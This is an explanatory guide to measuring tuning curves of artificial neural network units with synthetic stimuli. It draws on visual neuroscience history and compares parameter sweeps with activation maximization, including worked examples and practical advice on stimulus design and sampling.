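# Tuning-curve experiments on artificial neurons with synthetic stimuli

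## Tuning curves in brains and in artificial networks

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds as one property of a stimulus changes, such as the angle of a bar or the pitch of a tone. Physiologists have measured animal neurons this way since at least the 1950s. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, now do much the same with artificial neurons. The experimenter makes a set of stimuli that differ in one respect, presents them one by one and records the response to each. Most of these stimuli are synthetic, meaning they are drawn or computed for the experiment, so the experimenter knows exactly how they differ. A photograph of a leaning fence also contains tilted edges, but the neuron might be responding to the grass or sky in the picture instead.

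### Units, activations and the curve itself

An artificial neural network is made of layers of artificial neurons, called *units*. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight set in training, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*, the counterpart of a cell's firing rate. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example in which a unit with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its activation is 0.67. Another unit in the same layer receives the same inputs and has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.0, but its activation is 0 because the function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns every negative number into zero. The tuning curve of such a unit can therefore stay flat at zero while the sum varies widely.

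Many networks that classify images are convolutional, which means a layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. The units that share a kernel form a channel, with one unit for each position.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, define a cell's *receptive field* as the region of the retina or visual field from which light can influence the cell's firing. For an artificial unit, it is the part of the input that can affect the activation. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that people also use the term for the stimulus that drives a neuron most strongly, but *preferred stimulus* is a clearer name for that. In most experiments, the preferred stimulus is the one that produced the strongest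 response among those the experimenter tried.

With these terms the tuning curve takes one line:

f(θ) = a(s(θ))

Here θ is the value of the property that varies, s(θ) is the stimulus drawn with that value, and a is the unit's activation for that stimulus. The formula also applies when a is the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in a layer's activations that a trained decomposition picks out. The stimulus s also includes everything the experimenter holds constant, such as the size, position and contrast of a bar, so drawing a thinner bar may change f even though the unit has not changed.

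Many measured curves have one hump, and a Gaussian describes them fairly well:

f(θ) = b + A · exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose θ is the orientation of a bar, with b = 0.2, A = 1, μ = 45° and σ = 17.5°. The *peak* is at 45°, where the activation is 1.2. The *baseline* is 0.2, the level to which the curve sinks far from the peak. The *half-width at half-height* is the distance from the peak at which the curve has dropped halfway to the baseline, here to 0.7. For a Gaussian that distance is σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ, which comes to 20.6°, so the curve passes through 0.7 at 24.4° and again at 65.6°. Thirty degrees from the peak the activation is 0.43, and at sixty the curve is practically flat. Someone who took half-height as half of 1.2, ignoring the baseline, would report 23.7° for the same unit. (Strictly, orientation is circular, since a bar turned through 180° is the same bar again. For a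 hump this narrow the difference is negligible.)

The 20.6° is realistic. *Selectivity for orientation and direction of motion of single neurons* reports it as the mean half-width of 277 cells in the cat's visual cortex, measured with moving stripes. The half-widths ranged from 3.8° to 58°, and the most common value was near 13°.

### How physiologists came to the method

In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler mapped cells in the cat's retina with small spots of light. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later tried the same spots on cells in the visual cortex, but heard nothing from the loudspeaker that played the cells' impulses. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that in 1958, after hours on a single cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the edge of the slide rather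 than the dot. The edge had swept a faint straight shadow across the retina, at the angle that cell preferred.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded several hundred cells in anaesthetised cats and based their findings on 45 of them, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell responded weakly to a spot of light one degree across in the middle of its receptive field, and not at all to a spot eight degrees across that covered the whole field. They then placed a slit of light, one degree by eight, over the centre and rotated it in steps. The cell did not respond to the horizontal slit, but responses appeared as the slit neared vertical and rose quickly to a maximum.

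They could also explain the shape of the curve, at least roughly, from a map of the cell's responses that they had made with spots of light. The map showed a narrow upright strip where light excited the cell, with regions on either side where light suppressed it. A vertical slit filled the strip without touching those regions, while a tilted slit extended into them.

Many laboratories replaced bars and slits with *gratings*, patterns of parallel stripes. Four numbers define a grating: its orientation, its spatial frequency (how many stripes fit into a degree of visual angle), its phase (where the stripes fall) and its contrast. An experimenter can change any one without changing the others. If a cell only adds up the light across its field with fixed weights, its responses to gratings also determine its response to any image, so a cell that departs from this prediction must be doing more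 than adding. Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson had used gratings to separate retinal cells that add linearly from cells that do not. According to *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, several studies of the cortex from 1968 onward used gratings only to find out what the cells were selective for, and not for this kind of analysis. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) recount that the earliest recordings in cats and squirrel monkeys did not show very narrow tuning for spatial frequency.

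All this work concerned the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the signal from the eye first reaches the cortex. In a later visual area called V4, many cells respond to more complicated shapes, and a single angle can't describe what they respond to. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, built a set of 366 closed shapes by combining a few kinds of boundary piece: sharp points, outward curves of two sizes and inward curves of two sizes. Two macaques kept their eyes on a small dot while each shape appeared for half a second. One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged figures, all of which had a projection at the lower left.

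Pasupathy and Connor described each piece of a shape's outline by its curvature and its angular position around the shape's centre. They fitted each cell's responses with a Gaussian over those two properties, in effect a tuning curve with a second axis. The predicted response to a whole shape was the Gaussian's highest value at any piece of the outline. For most cells this worked much better than a fit based on the orientation of edges or of the shape's long axis. They also subtracted each cell's background rate, which is its firing rate with no shape on the screen. After this subtraction, the lower-left cell's responses ran from about −6 to 38 impulses per second, so some shapes pushed it below its background rate. People also call this rate the baseline, but it is a different quantity from the baseline of a fitted curve. The nearest equivalent of the background rate in an artificial unit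 is its activation for a blank image.

### Selectivity, invariance and equivariance

*Selectivity* is how much a neuron's response differs between stimuli. Of the 303 cortical cells in the 1962 study, Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 as "simple", meaning that a map made with spots of light roughly predicted their other responses. The common kind of simple cell, with a narrow central strip, was strongly selective for orientation. Turning a well-placed slit by more than five or ten degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish its response.

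*Invariance* means that the response stays the same when some named property changes. The other 70 cells were "complex", and one of them did not respond to round spots but did respond to a thin horizontal slit. The slit's position within the three-degree receptive field mattered little as long as it stayed horizontal. However, the cell fired when the light came on in the lower half of the field and when it went off in the upper half, so whether the cell is invariant to position depends on which impulses one counts. In a looser sense, invariance also covers cases in which the responses to different shapes shrink as the stimulus moves but keep the same ranking.

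One neuron can be selective for one property and invariant to another. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2015) illustrates its method with a unit that responds best to a small striped patch at 45°. The unit's response holds when the stripes slide sideways within the patch but falls when the patch is turned.

*Equivariance* is a property of a set of units. When the image shifts, the pattern of activations across the set shifts with it, but no single unit has to be invariant, and its own activation may change completely. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 kernels, each repeated across a 55 by 55 grid of positions four pixels apart. If the image shifts four pixels to the right, each activation reappears one step to the right on the grid, except at the borders. If the image shifts two pixels, the match is only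 approximate because the shift falls between grid points. These figures come from *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018), which tested AlexNet with the V4 shapes.

### What changes when the neuron is artificial

An artificial unit's activation is the same each time a trained network is shown the same image, but a cell's response varies from one presentation to the next. Pasupathy and Connor therefore ran through the whole shape set at least three times for each cell, and usually five. At five shapes per trial, five rounds took 366 trials of 3.75 seconds, so the monkey had to hold its gaze for about 23 minutes, not counting pauses. Repeats add nothing for an artificial unit, and any spread in its results has to come from varying the stimulus. Because of this difference, Pospisil and colleagues had to correct for the variability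 of the V4 cells before they could compare how well one model fitted cells and units.

In an artificial network, recording time more or less stops being a limit. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) describes recording every neuron in a network over millions of natural images as nothing unusual. An electrode picks up a few cells at best, and the experimenter then chooses among those. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 cells, pursued 222 that seemed responsive to curves or complex shapes, and completed enough repeats on 109. They often passed over cells that appeared sensitive only to the orientation of a bar, so their results describe a selected group of V4 cells, as they acknowledge. In a network, one can test an entire layer and report what share of it shows the effect. Because a convolutional layer consists of repeated copies, Pospisil and colleagues needed to test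 only 22,096 distinct units in AlexNet, which has more than 1.5 million in total.

Anyone with a copy of the network can also return to the same unit years later and check a published tuning curve, whereas a physiologist loses contact with a cell within hours.

Researchers can also read an artificial network's weights directly. Hubel and Wiesel inferred the layout of excitation and suppression from responses to spots of light. For a unit in the first layer of a network, the kernel is that layout, and anyone can calculate the tuning curve from it. This gets much harder in deeper layers. Barrett and colleagues report that AlexNet has 60 million parameters and admit that full access has not made networks easy to understand. Even so, the same advantages apply to language models. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, a neuroscientist's report on a talk Olah gave at a neuroscience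 conference, ccli (2026) agrees that language models are easier to study than brains, since researchers can freeze and reset them and run vastly more tests than on a mouse.

Access to the weights also makes *activation maximization*, or feature visualization, practical. The procedure starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats until it produces an *optimized image*. Tsai and Cox define the goal as finding the image x with the largest a(x) among all images of equal energy, ‖x‖ = E, since without such a limit the search could keep raising the contrast. Their version skips the pixel-by-pixel calculation and instead tries many nearby images and moves toward those with higher activation, which in principle would also work on a living cell. Neither version is guaranteed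 to find the best image, and Tsai and Cox repeated each search from different random starts. Olah values the method because anything in the finished image got there by raising the activation, but adds a caveat about the extra constraints that researchers impose on the search.

Experimenters can run trials quickly on an artificial network, but they still have to choose a family of stimuli to measure a tuning curve. An image for AlexNet is 227 pixels square in three colours, which at 256 levels per colour allows more than 10^370,000 different images, so a few million trials cover a negligible fraction of them. Tsai and Cox call the space of possible stimuli effectively infinite. Researchers also disagree about whether drawn stimuli are a fair test of units trained on photographs.

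The wrong family of stimuli can make a neuron seem unresponsive, as Kuffler's spots did in the visual cortex. Even a reasonable family can miss part of a tuning curve. Pasupathy and Connor measured curvature on a scale from −1, a sharp notch, to 1, a sharp point, but their shapes covered only −0.31 to 1. They left out the sharper notches because the set was already large and earlier recordings had shown that V4 cells tend to respond more strongly to outward curves. If a cell's response peaked at −0.8, their shapes could have shown only one side of the peak.

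## What a sweep shows that an optimized image does not

Before drawing any stimuli, the experimenter has to decide which claim the stimuli will test. "This unit detects curves" can mean at least four things. Researchers who studied curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, named them causality, generality, purity and family. An optimized image is good evidence for causality but much weaker evidence for the other three.

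### Four claims about a unit

*Causality* means that the curves themselves raise the activation, not something that tends to appear with them, such as the numerals on a clock. An optimized image supports this claim for the reason Olah gives, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also defends the method as a way to separate causes from correlates. A sweep supports the claim too, because its curves are drawn on a blank background, without the objects that tend to appear with them.

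*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the search for an optimized image can end at "fooling" inputs, which excite a unit without resembling any natural image. The hand-designed constraints that researchers add to prevent this can introduce their own biases.

*Generality* means that the unit responds to many kinds of curve, whether wide or tight, dark or light, plain or textured. A single optimized image has one radius and one set of colours, so it provides almost no evidence of generality. A sweep can provide that evidence, but only for the properties that the experimenter varied. If the sweep varied radius and colour but not line thickness, it does not show whether thickness matters.

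*Purity* means that the unit does not also respond to an unrelated feature, which would make it *polysemantic*. Neither optimization nor a sweep can establish purity alone. If many optimization runs from different starting points all produce curves, the unit probably has no other preference of equal strength, but the runs could miss a weaker one because each moves toward the strongest response it can find. A sweep of curves cannot reveal responses to other shapes. Adding other shapes can disprove purity if the unit responds to one of them, but supporting purity takes a broad sample of natural images, including the many that activate the unit only weakly.

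A *family* is a set of units that together cover a property, for example every orientation a curve can have. Optimized images suggest where each unit's peak lies, but coverage also depends on the width of the tuning curves. Suppose ten units have peaks 36° apart around the full circle. A curve oriented halfway between two neighbouring peaks is 18° from each. If the tuning curves are Gaussian with σ = 17.5° and no baseline, both units respond to it at 59% of their maximum. With σ = 6° they respond at about 1%, and the set has ten gaps in its coverage. The ten optimized images could look the same in both cases.

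### Two units with the same optimized image

A small worked example shows how much one picture can leave open. Let x be an image patch, written as a list of pixel values measured from mid-gray. Let g0 and g90 be two striped patches with the same orientation and spacing, except that the stripes of g90 sit a quarter of a cycle to one side. Both have length 1, meaning that their squared pixel values add up to 1, and they are orthogonal, so g0·g90 = 0. (The dot means: multiply the two patches pixel by pixel and add the products.) Now define two units:

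simple(x) = max(0, g0·x)

complex(x) = √((g0·x)² + (g90·x)²)

Hubel and Wiesel named simple and complex cells, and trained networks contain rough counterparts of both. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, striped filters in that network almost always come in pairs that are negatives of each other. Some units in the next layer respond to similar patterns even when the position changes somewhat.

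Suppose a researcher runs activation maximization on each unit, allowing only patches of length 1. Both units have a maximum activation of 1. Only g0 produces this maximum in the simple unit, and g0 also produces it in the complex unit. The search can therefore return the same patch of stripes for both units, with the same activation.

To tell them apart, slide the stripes sideways by varying the phase φ:

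s(φ) = cos φ · g0 + sin φ · g90

Every patch in this sweep has length 1, so the contrast stays fixed while the stripes move. Because the two filters are orthogonal, g0·s(φ) is cos φ and g90·s(φ) is sin φ. The simple unit gives max(0, cos φ), and the complex unit gives √(cos² φ + sin² φ), which is always 1.

| Phase φ | g0·s(φ) | Simple unit | Complex unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
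| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 180° the light and dark stripes have changed places. The simple unit no longer responds, while the complex unit's activation hasn't moved.

The same sweep can distinguish between competing descriptions of a unit. The patch g0 fits "a light stripe in this exact place", "stripes at this angle, wherever they fall" and "anything with strong contrast". A unit that responds only to a light stripe in this exact place should stop responding at a phase of 180°, but one that responds to stripes at this angle wherever they fall should not. Strong contrast could still explain the complex unit's responses to the phase sweep, so the experimenter has to rotate the stripes to rule it out. Pasupathy and Connor similarly compared curvature with edge orientation as explanations for responses in V4.

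Averaging over phase can also obscure the difference between the simple and complex units. Over a full cycle of phases, the simple unit's mean activation is 1/π, or about 0.32, against 1 for the complex unit. An orientation curve averaged over phase would therefore have nearly the same shape for both, but would be lower for the simple unit. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) used gratings to test artificial units in models of the mouse visual cortex, and averaged its orientation curves over phase and spatial frequency. It also measured a separate phase curve for each unit at the unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency, which would show a difference like this one.

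Sweeps have a weakness that optimization mostly avoids. As *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) points out, a researcher must typically suspect that a neuron encodes a property, such as phase, before testing for it. Activation maximization can turn up stripes in a unit the researcher had no hypothesis about.

### Extreme images and ordinary ones

An optimized image is an extreme case by design and can be far from ordinary images. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) measured that distance with a search that, like Tsai and Cox's, does not need the network's weights. Their program produces 20 images with an image generator, records the unit's activation for each, and breeds the next 20 from those that activated it most. Over 500 rounds, it presents 10,000 images.

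Xiao and Kreiman's example is an output unit trained to detect goldfish in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The best of 10,000 random photographs from ImageNet produced an activation of 30.67. The best of all 1.43 million photographs, which showed a goldfish, produced 40.55, and the optimized image produced 72.42. They tested 28 layers across seven networks, and in 26 of those layers the optimized images, taken together, produced higher activations than the best photographs.

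This makes it risky to infer a unit's typical behaviour from its optimized image. No photograph in ImageNet drives the unit to between 40.55 and its optimized peak of 72.42, a gap that covers 44% of the range from zero to that peak. None of the 10,000 random photographs reached even half the peak, 36.2. The half-width at half-height of a sweep centred on the optimized image would therefore describe responses that the unit almost never gives to photographs. Even if correct, it may reveal little about how the unit responds to a picture that drives it to 5 or 10.

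*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an optimized stimulus activated a modelled face area of the brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. It cautions that this does not mean the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense.

The maximum may be higher than 72.42. In an earlier version of the work, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) found that starting the search from a unit's best photographs led to somewhat higher activations in the later layers. They concluded that 10,000 presentations do not necessarily reach the global maximum.

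They also tried something close to a sweep. Searches from different random starts gave different images with similar activations, so they took two optimized images for the same unit and measured its activation for a series of blends between them. The blends were generally much stronger stimuli than most photographs. In the later layers, though, the midpoint activated the units less than either end did, which the two optimized images alone would not have revealed. Either those units have separate groups of strong stimuli, or the region of strong stimuli is curved and the straight line between the two images leaves it.

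Xiao and Kreiman themselves argue that a best stimulus, or even a varied set of such stimuli, does not fully describe a neuron, because it mixes together what the neuron is tuned to, what it ignores and how context affects it. They recommend using optimized images to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses in further experiments.

### The shape of the response around a peak

An optimized image can still tell the experimenter where to put the sweep. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, ran both steps on neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They first let a recording site's firing rate guide an image generator, BigGAN, toward pictures that drove the site harder. From the final picture they then moved away in steps along 10 to 20 directions and measured

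r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here z* is the list of numbers from which the generator G made the final picture, v is a direction in the space of such lists, α is the distance moved along v, and f is the firing rate. They adjusted the steps so that each changed the picture by a comparable amount on a measure of visual similarity. The result is a tuning curve, although the property on its horizontal axis usually has no name.

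The shape of the tuning curves depended on how much the search had raised the firing rate. After searches that raised it strongly, 342 directions showed significant tuning, with 52% of the curves bell-shaped and 12% ramps, which rise or fall all the way across. After weak searches, only 103 directions did, with 25% bells and 36% ramps. Wang and Ponce attribute this to position, since a sweep gives a bell if it passes through a peak and a ramp if it stays on the slope. If they are right, two laboratories could report different kinds of tuning for the same neuron just because they started from different pictures. A ramp is therefore weak evidence that a unit's response keeps rising as some property increases.

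Wang and Ponce had earlier tried to describe the responses of artificial units in all directions at once. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) treats each image as a point in a landscape whose height is the unit's activation. A *level set* is the collection of all images that give the same activation, like a contour line on a map. Moving along it changes the image but not the activation, so this is a very general form of invariance. In the example above, the patches of length 1 that drive the complex unit to its maximum form a circle, with one point for each phase, while only one such patch exists for the simple unit.

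Wang and Ponce studied 60 units in each of six layers of ResNet50-robust, an image classifier trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Starting from each unit's optimized image, they searched for pictures that produced a given activation but looked as different as possible from that image. They then repeated the search from random starting points. In every layer, the random starts led to pictures further from the optimized image, 1.5 to 1.6 times as far in two middle layers. Wang and Ponce take this to mean that a unit usually has several peaks with no ridge joining them. This follows only if a search starting from the peak could have reached every picture connected to it, which is hard to guarantee in so many dimensions.

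They also compared the distances from a single peak to the furthest and nearest images with the same activation. In the second-to-last layer the ratio averaged 1.77, so activation fell off at a fairly similar rate in every direction. The ratio was much larger in the middle layers, where the peaks are long and narrow, so some changes to the image barely affect the unit and others quickly silence it. Near a round peak, the width measured along one property is a fair guide to the width along others, but it may be badly misleading for a unit in the middle layers. The optimized image shows only the top of the peak, not whether the peak is round or narrow.

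Some level sets have an obvious meaning. The responses of one neuron in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, guided the generator to a round, reddish-pink object. The pictures that drove the neuron to 80% of its maximum formed a loop, along which the object changed through nearly all the hues. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. Most loops were much harder to describe. Wang and Ponce suspect that changes with a name, such as rotation, are a small fraction of all the changes a neuron or unit ignores. That limits sweeps too, since experimenters nearly always vary properties they can name. It also means that a claim of invariance is not very informative unless it specifies the change, because almost any unit is invariant to something.

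### Images that lower the activation

Activation maximization searches only for stimuli that increase a neuron's response. This may not matter much for an orientation-selective cell, since the least effective angle is often perpendicular to the best one. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that low responses are more informative in later visual areas. It reports recordings from macaque area V4, where many neurons have *anti-preferred* stimuli, particular images that reduce their response.

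The first sign was the distribution of responses to natural images. If a neuron barely responds to most images but responds strongly to a few, the distribution has one long tail, and its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is around 2 or more. If some images excite the neuron and others suppress it, the distribution has two tails and a skewness nearer 0. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of the image classifier ResNet50, and 4.43 for units in a late layer.

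Gondur and colleagues then tested the idea directly. They trained a model of each neuron on its recorded responses and used it to choose the ten photographs, out of 500,000, that should drive the neuron most and the ten that should drive it least. In later recordings, the neurons mostly responded as predicted. The typical response to a preferred image ranked at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the typical response to an anti-preferred image at about the 5th. The anti-preferred images also held the firing rate below its level for a blank gray screen, so they suppressed the neuron rather than merely failing to excite it. Many of them were as vivid and detailed as the preferred images.

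*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes monkey neurons by both their preferred and anti-preferred images, which it finds by running 1.2 million photographs through models of the neurons. It first equalizes the photographs' contrast, so that a low response does not just mean a faint picture. Among the V4 model neurons, two with similar preferred features were no more likely than chance to share their anti-preferred features, though Gondur and colleagues note that 219 neurons is a small sample for this question. Apparently, then, one cannot guess the anti-preferred image from the preferred one, and an optimized image of the usual kind, which shows only what a neuron prefers, would miss half of such a neuron's selectivity.

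Knowing both ends of a neuron's response range also helps to predict the responses in between. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the V4 models from a limited number of images and tested them on new photographs. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred photographs worked better than random ones, while preferred photographs alone worked worse. Images synthesized to maximize and minimize the response did poorly, probably, they say, because they stray too far from natural photographs and vary too little. This is fairly direct evidence that optimized images, even from both ends, are a poor basis for predicting ordinary responses.

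Artificial units are a partial exception. When the same test used ResNet50 units, preferred photographs alone led to better predictions than random ones, as one would expect if the units mostly respond to one kind of thing. Adding the anti-preferred photographs still improved the predictions considerably. Someone who sees only dogs while learning about a dog-detecting unit may focus on breed and fur and never find out that the unit ignores cats and aeroplanes.

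ReLU replaces an artificial unit's negative sums with 0, but an experimenter can recover them by recording the sum before ReLU is applied. In the phase sweep, the simple unit's activation is 0 at both 90° and 180°, but the sums are 0 and −1. The patch at 90° has no effect on the sum, while the patch at 180° lowers it as much as g0 raises it. The complex unit has no such opposing patch. Its lowest value is 0, which any patch orthogonal to both filters produces, including a blank one.

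### Running the search for variety

Optimization can produce more than one image for a unit. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimization generally yields one extreme example, and proposes adding a *diversity term*, which rewards producing several images that differ from one another. For units in the lower layers, this can reveal different facets of what they respond to.

The reply works for the two striped units. Gradient ascent on the complex unit keeps the phase of the starting noise, so a few runs would return stripes in different places. On the simple unit, every successful run ends at g0. A researcher who compared the two sets of images would probably guess that the complex unit ignores phase, without drawing any stimuli.

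What the set of images lacks is a scale. Consider a third unit that gives less weight to the shifted filter:

√((g0·x)² + 0.64 (g90·x)²)

It gives 1 at 0°, 0.91 at 45° and 0.8 at 90°. With a diversity term, the search may well return stripes at all these phases, as it does for the complex unit. Whether it includes the stripes at 90° depends on how much loss of activation the researcher accepts for variety. The phase sweep measures the 20% drop directly, and the experimenter's tolerance determines whether the unit still counts as invariant.

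## Designing the stimuli and recording responses

An experimenter running a sweep has to decide what to vary, how to make the pictures, what to hold constant, how finely to sample, which number to record and which controls to run. It helps to settle these roughly in that order, since each choice limits the next. Most of the usual mistakes produce a recognizable pattern in the plot.

### Choosing what to vary

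A unit's optimized image and the photographs that activate it most can suggest which features to vary in the synthetic stimuli. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) used both to study fifteen units in InceptionV1. The optimized images all had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The photographs often showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, so the units might have been detecting the edges of objects, but one photograph showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, where the texture changes within a single object. The researchers therefore made stimuli without object outlines, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies.

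Relying only on photographs to design the stimuli can be misleading. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve-detecting unit in InceptionV1 show clocks, but moving a clock's hands would probably have produced a flat tuning curve.

A truly invariant unit also produces a flat line, but the height of the line helps tell the two cases apart. If the line is high compared with the unit's activations for photographs, the unit is invariant to the property. If it is low, the drawings probably lack something the unit responds to. In the last layers of AlexNet, for example, Pospisil and colleagues found that the V4 shapes produced only a third to a half of the range of activations that photographs did. They suspect that those units respond to combinations of features that simple shapes don't contain.

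### Photographs or drawings

An experimenter can rotate a photograph that already activates the unit, which preserves its texture, shading and clutter. The researchers who studied curve detectors began this way. But the radius of the curve in a photograph is unlabeled, and rotating the photograph also rotates everything else in it. A drawing avoids both problems, but a clean line on a blank background looks little like anything in the training set. Both sweeps are worth running, and if they peak at different angles, the difference needs an explanation.

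Rotating a square photograph leaves empty corners, whose borders are strong edges that turn with the picture. The remedy is to start with a larger one. To cut out a 224-pixel square at any angle, the experimenter needs an original at least 317 pixels across. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, prepared photographs this way, cropping them oversized, rotating them and then cutting out the centre. (They used them to train sparse autoencoders, and rotated them because natural photographs favour some orientations over others.)

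Rotating an image also blurs it, except at multiples of 90°, where every pixel lands exactly on the pixel grid. At other angles the software has to blend neighbouring pixels. A unit that responds to fine texture may then show four narrow peaks, 90° apart, that are unrelated to its preferred orientation.

Drawn lines have a related problem, because the simplest line-drawing routines fill one pixel per column, or one per row if the line is steep. A horizontal line 20 pixels long fills 20 pixels, but the same line at 45° fills only 14, so it has 30% less light. A unit that responds to the amount of light will respond less at 45° and 135°. Drawing the line at several times its final size and averaging down removes most of the effect. Textures can also vary with rotation, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that one of its textures, made from cosine waves at right angles, is not exactly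 the same at every angle.

All these artefacts tend to repeat every 90° and appear at the same angles in otherwise dissimilar units. It is therefore useful to plot a layer's average curve before interpreting any one unit.

### Size, contrast and background

Receptive fields in AlexNet's convolutional layers range from 11 pixels across in the first layer to 163 in the fifth. Pospisil and colleagues made their largest shape 32 pixels wide, which fits inside the receptive fields of every layer but the first and leaves room to move it. They left out the first layer because shapes small enough to fit into 11 pixels would have had too few pixels to preserve their outlines.

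If a stimulus is larger than the receptive field, the unit receives only part of it. A first-layer unit at the centre of a 32-pixel white disc receives only white pixels, and so does one at the centre of a large white square, so the two stimuli produce identical activations. The problem is harder to spot with arcs. Once the radius is much larger than the receptive field, every arc is almost straight within the field, so the curve for radius levels off while the curve for orientation still looks normal. Someone could easily mistake this for insensitivity to curvature.

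The receptive field width calculated from the network's layout is only an upper limit. Pospisil and colleagues also measured the width by sliding the shapes sideways two pixels at a time and noting where any shape changed the activation from its value for the blank background.

That background is itself a choice. Pospisil and colleagues drew white shapes on black. A unit that needs a dark line on a light ground may stay at zero throughout such a sweep and show a normal curve once the experimenter inverts the pictures, so it is safest to run both polarities. Gratings avoid part of the problem because they can vary evenly around gray. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* computes the brightness at pixel (x, y) as

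I(x, y) = μ + (c/2) · sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

where μ is the mean brightness, set to 0.5, c is the contrast, f is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, θ is the orientation and φ is the phase. At full contrast, c = 1, the stripes run from black to white.

Such stripes fill the whole image and stop abruptly at its frame, which stays still while the stripes turn. Mohan and colleagues instead multiplied their gratings by a Gaussian window, so that the stripes fade out towards the edge. They tested vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and exchange information among all of them. An image 224 pixels wide is 14 patches of 16 pixels across, and 14 samples can capture at most 7 cycles of the stripes. Finer stripes can look like coarser ones from patch to patch, which may add a false second hump to a frequency curve. Mohan and colleagues kept their frequencies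 below 7 cycles per image.

The experimenter also has to keep the tuning curve from merely following the strength of the picture. A common measure of strength is the image's energy, the sum of the squared differences between its pixels and the background:

E = Σ (xᵢ − b)²

Suppose a sweep compares quarter-circles with radii of 10 and 40 pixels. The arcs are 15.7 and 62.8 pixels long, so at equal thickness and contrast the larger one has four times the energy. A unit whose activation grows with radius may just be responding to the extra energy. To give both arcs the same energy E₀, one can multiply every pixel's difference from the background by √(E₀/E), where E is the arc's original energy. The larger arc then has half the contrast of the smaller one, which puts it at a disadvantage if the unit's receptive field covers only part of it. One could instead keep the length at 15.7 pixels, but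 then the larger arc bends through only 22.5° instead of 90°. No choice holds everything constant, so it helps to plot the energy beneath the tuning curve and check whether the two rise together.

A separate contrast sweep shows how much such differences matter. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* measures each unit at eight contrasts from 0 to 1, using the unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency. If the activation has already levelled off at the contrast used, a modest change in energy will hardly affect it. Pospisil and colleagues dimmed their shapes from 255 to 100 on a scale with a maximum of 255 and found little difference, which they attribute to AlexNet's normalization layers.

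### Choosing the step size

Suppose a unit has a Gaussian tuning curve with σ = 17° and no baseline, which gives a half-width at half-height of 20°. If the experimenter samples every 30°, the peak may fall midway between two samples, 15° from each. Both samples then read

exp(−15² / (2 · 17²)) = 0.68

or 68% of the true peak. If a sample happens to land on the peak, it reads 100%, and its two neighbours read 21%.

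The measured width also varies. Joining the samples with straight lines gives a half-width of 19° in the lucky case and 31° in the unlucky one. Identical units with peaks at different angles would therefore look like a mixture of tall, sharp units and short, broad ones.

For a Gaussian with half-width h and a step of Δ, the lowest possible reading of the peak is 2 to the power −(Δ/2h)². With h = 20° this gives:

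| Step | Largest distance from the peak | Lowest reading of the peak | Samples above half-height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 15° | 68% | 1 or 2 |
| 20° | 10° | 84% | about 2 |
| 10° | 5° | 96% | about 4 |
| 5° | 2.5° | 99% | about 8 |

A step of half the half-width therefore costs at most 4% of the peak.

Physiologists often accept coarse steps between stimuli because every sample takes recording time. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* presented gratings moving in 12 directions, 30° apart, repeated each one five to ten times, and fitted Gaussians to the responses. A fit can recover a peak that lies between two samples only if the real curve has roughly the assumed shape, and it can't recover a narrow second peak that every sample missed.

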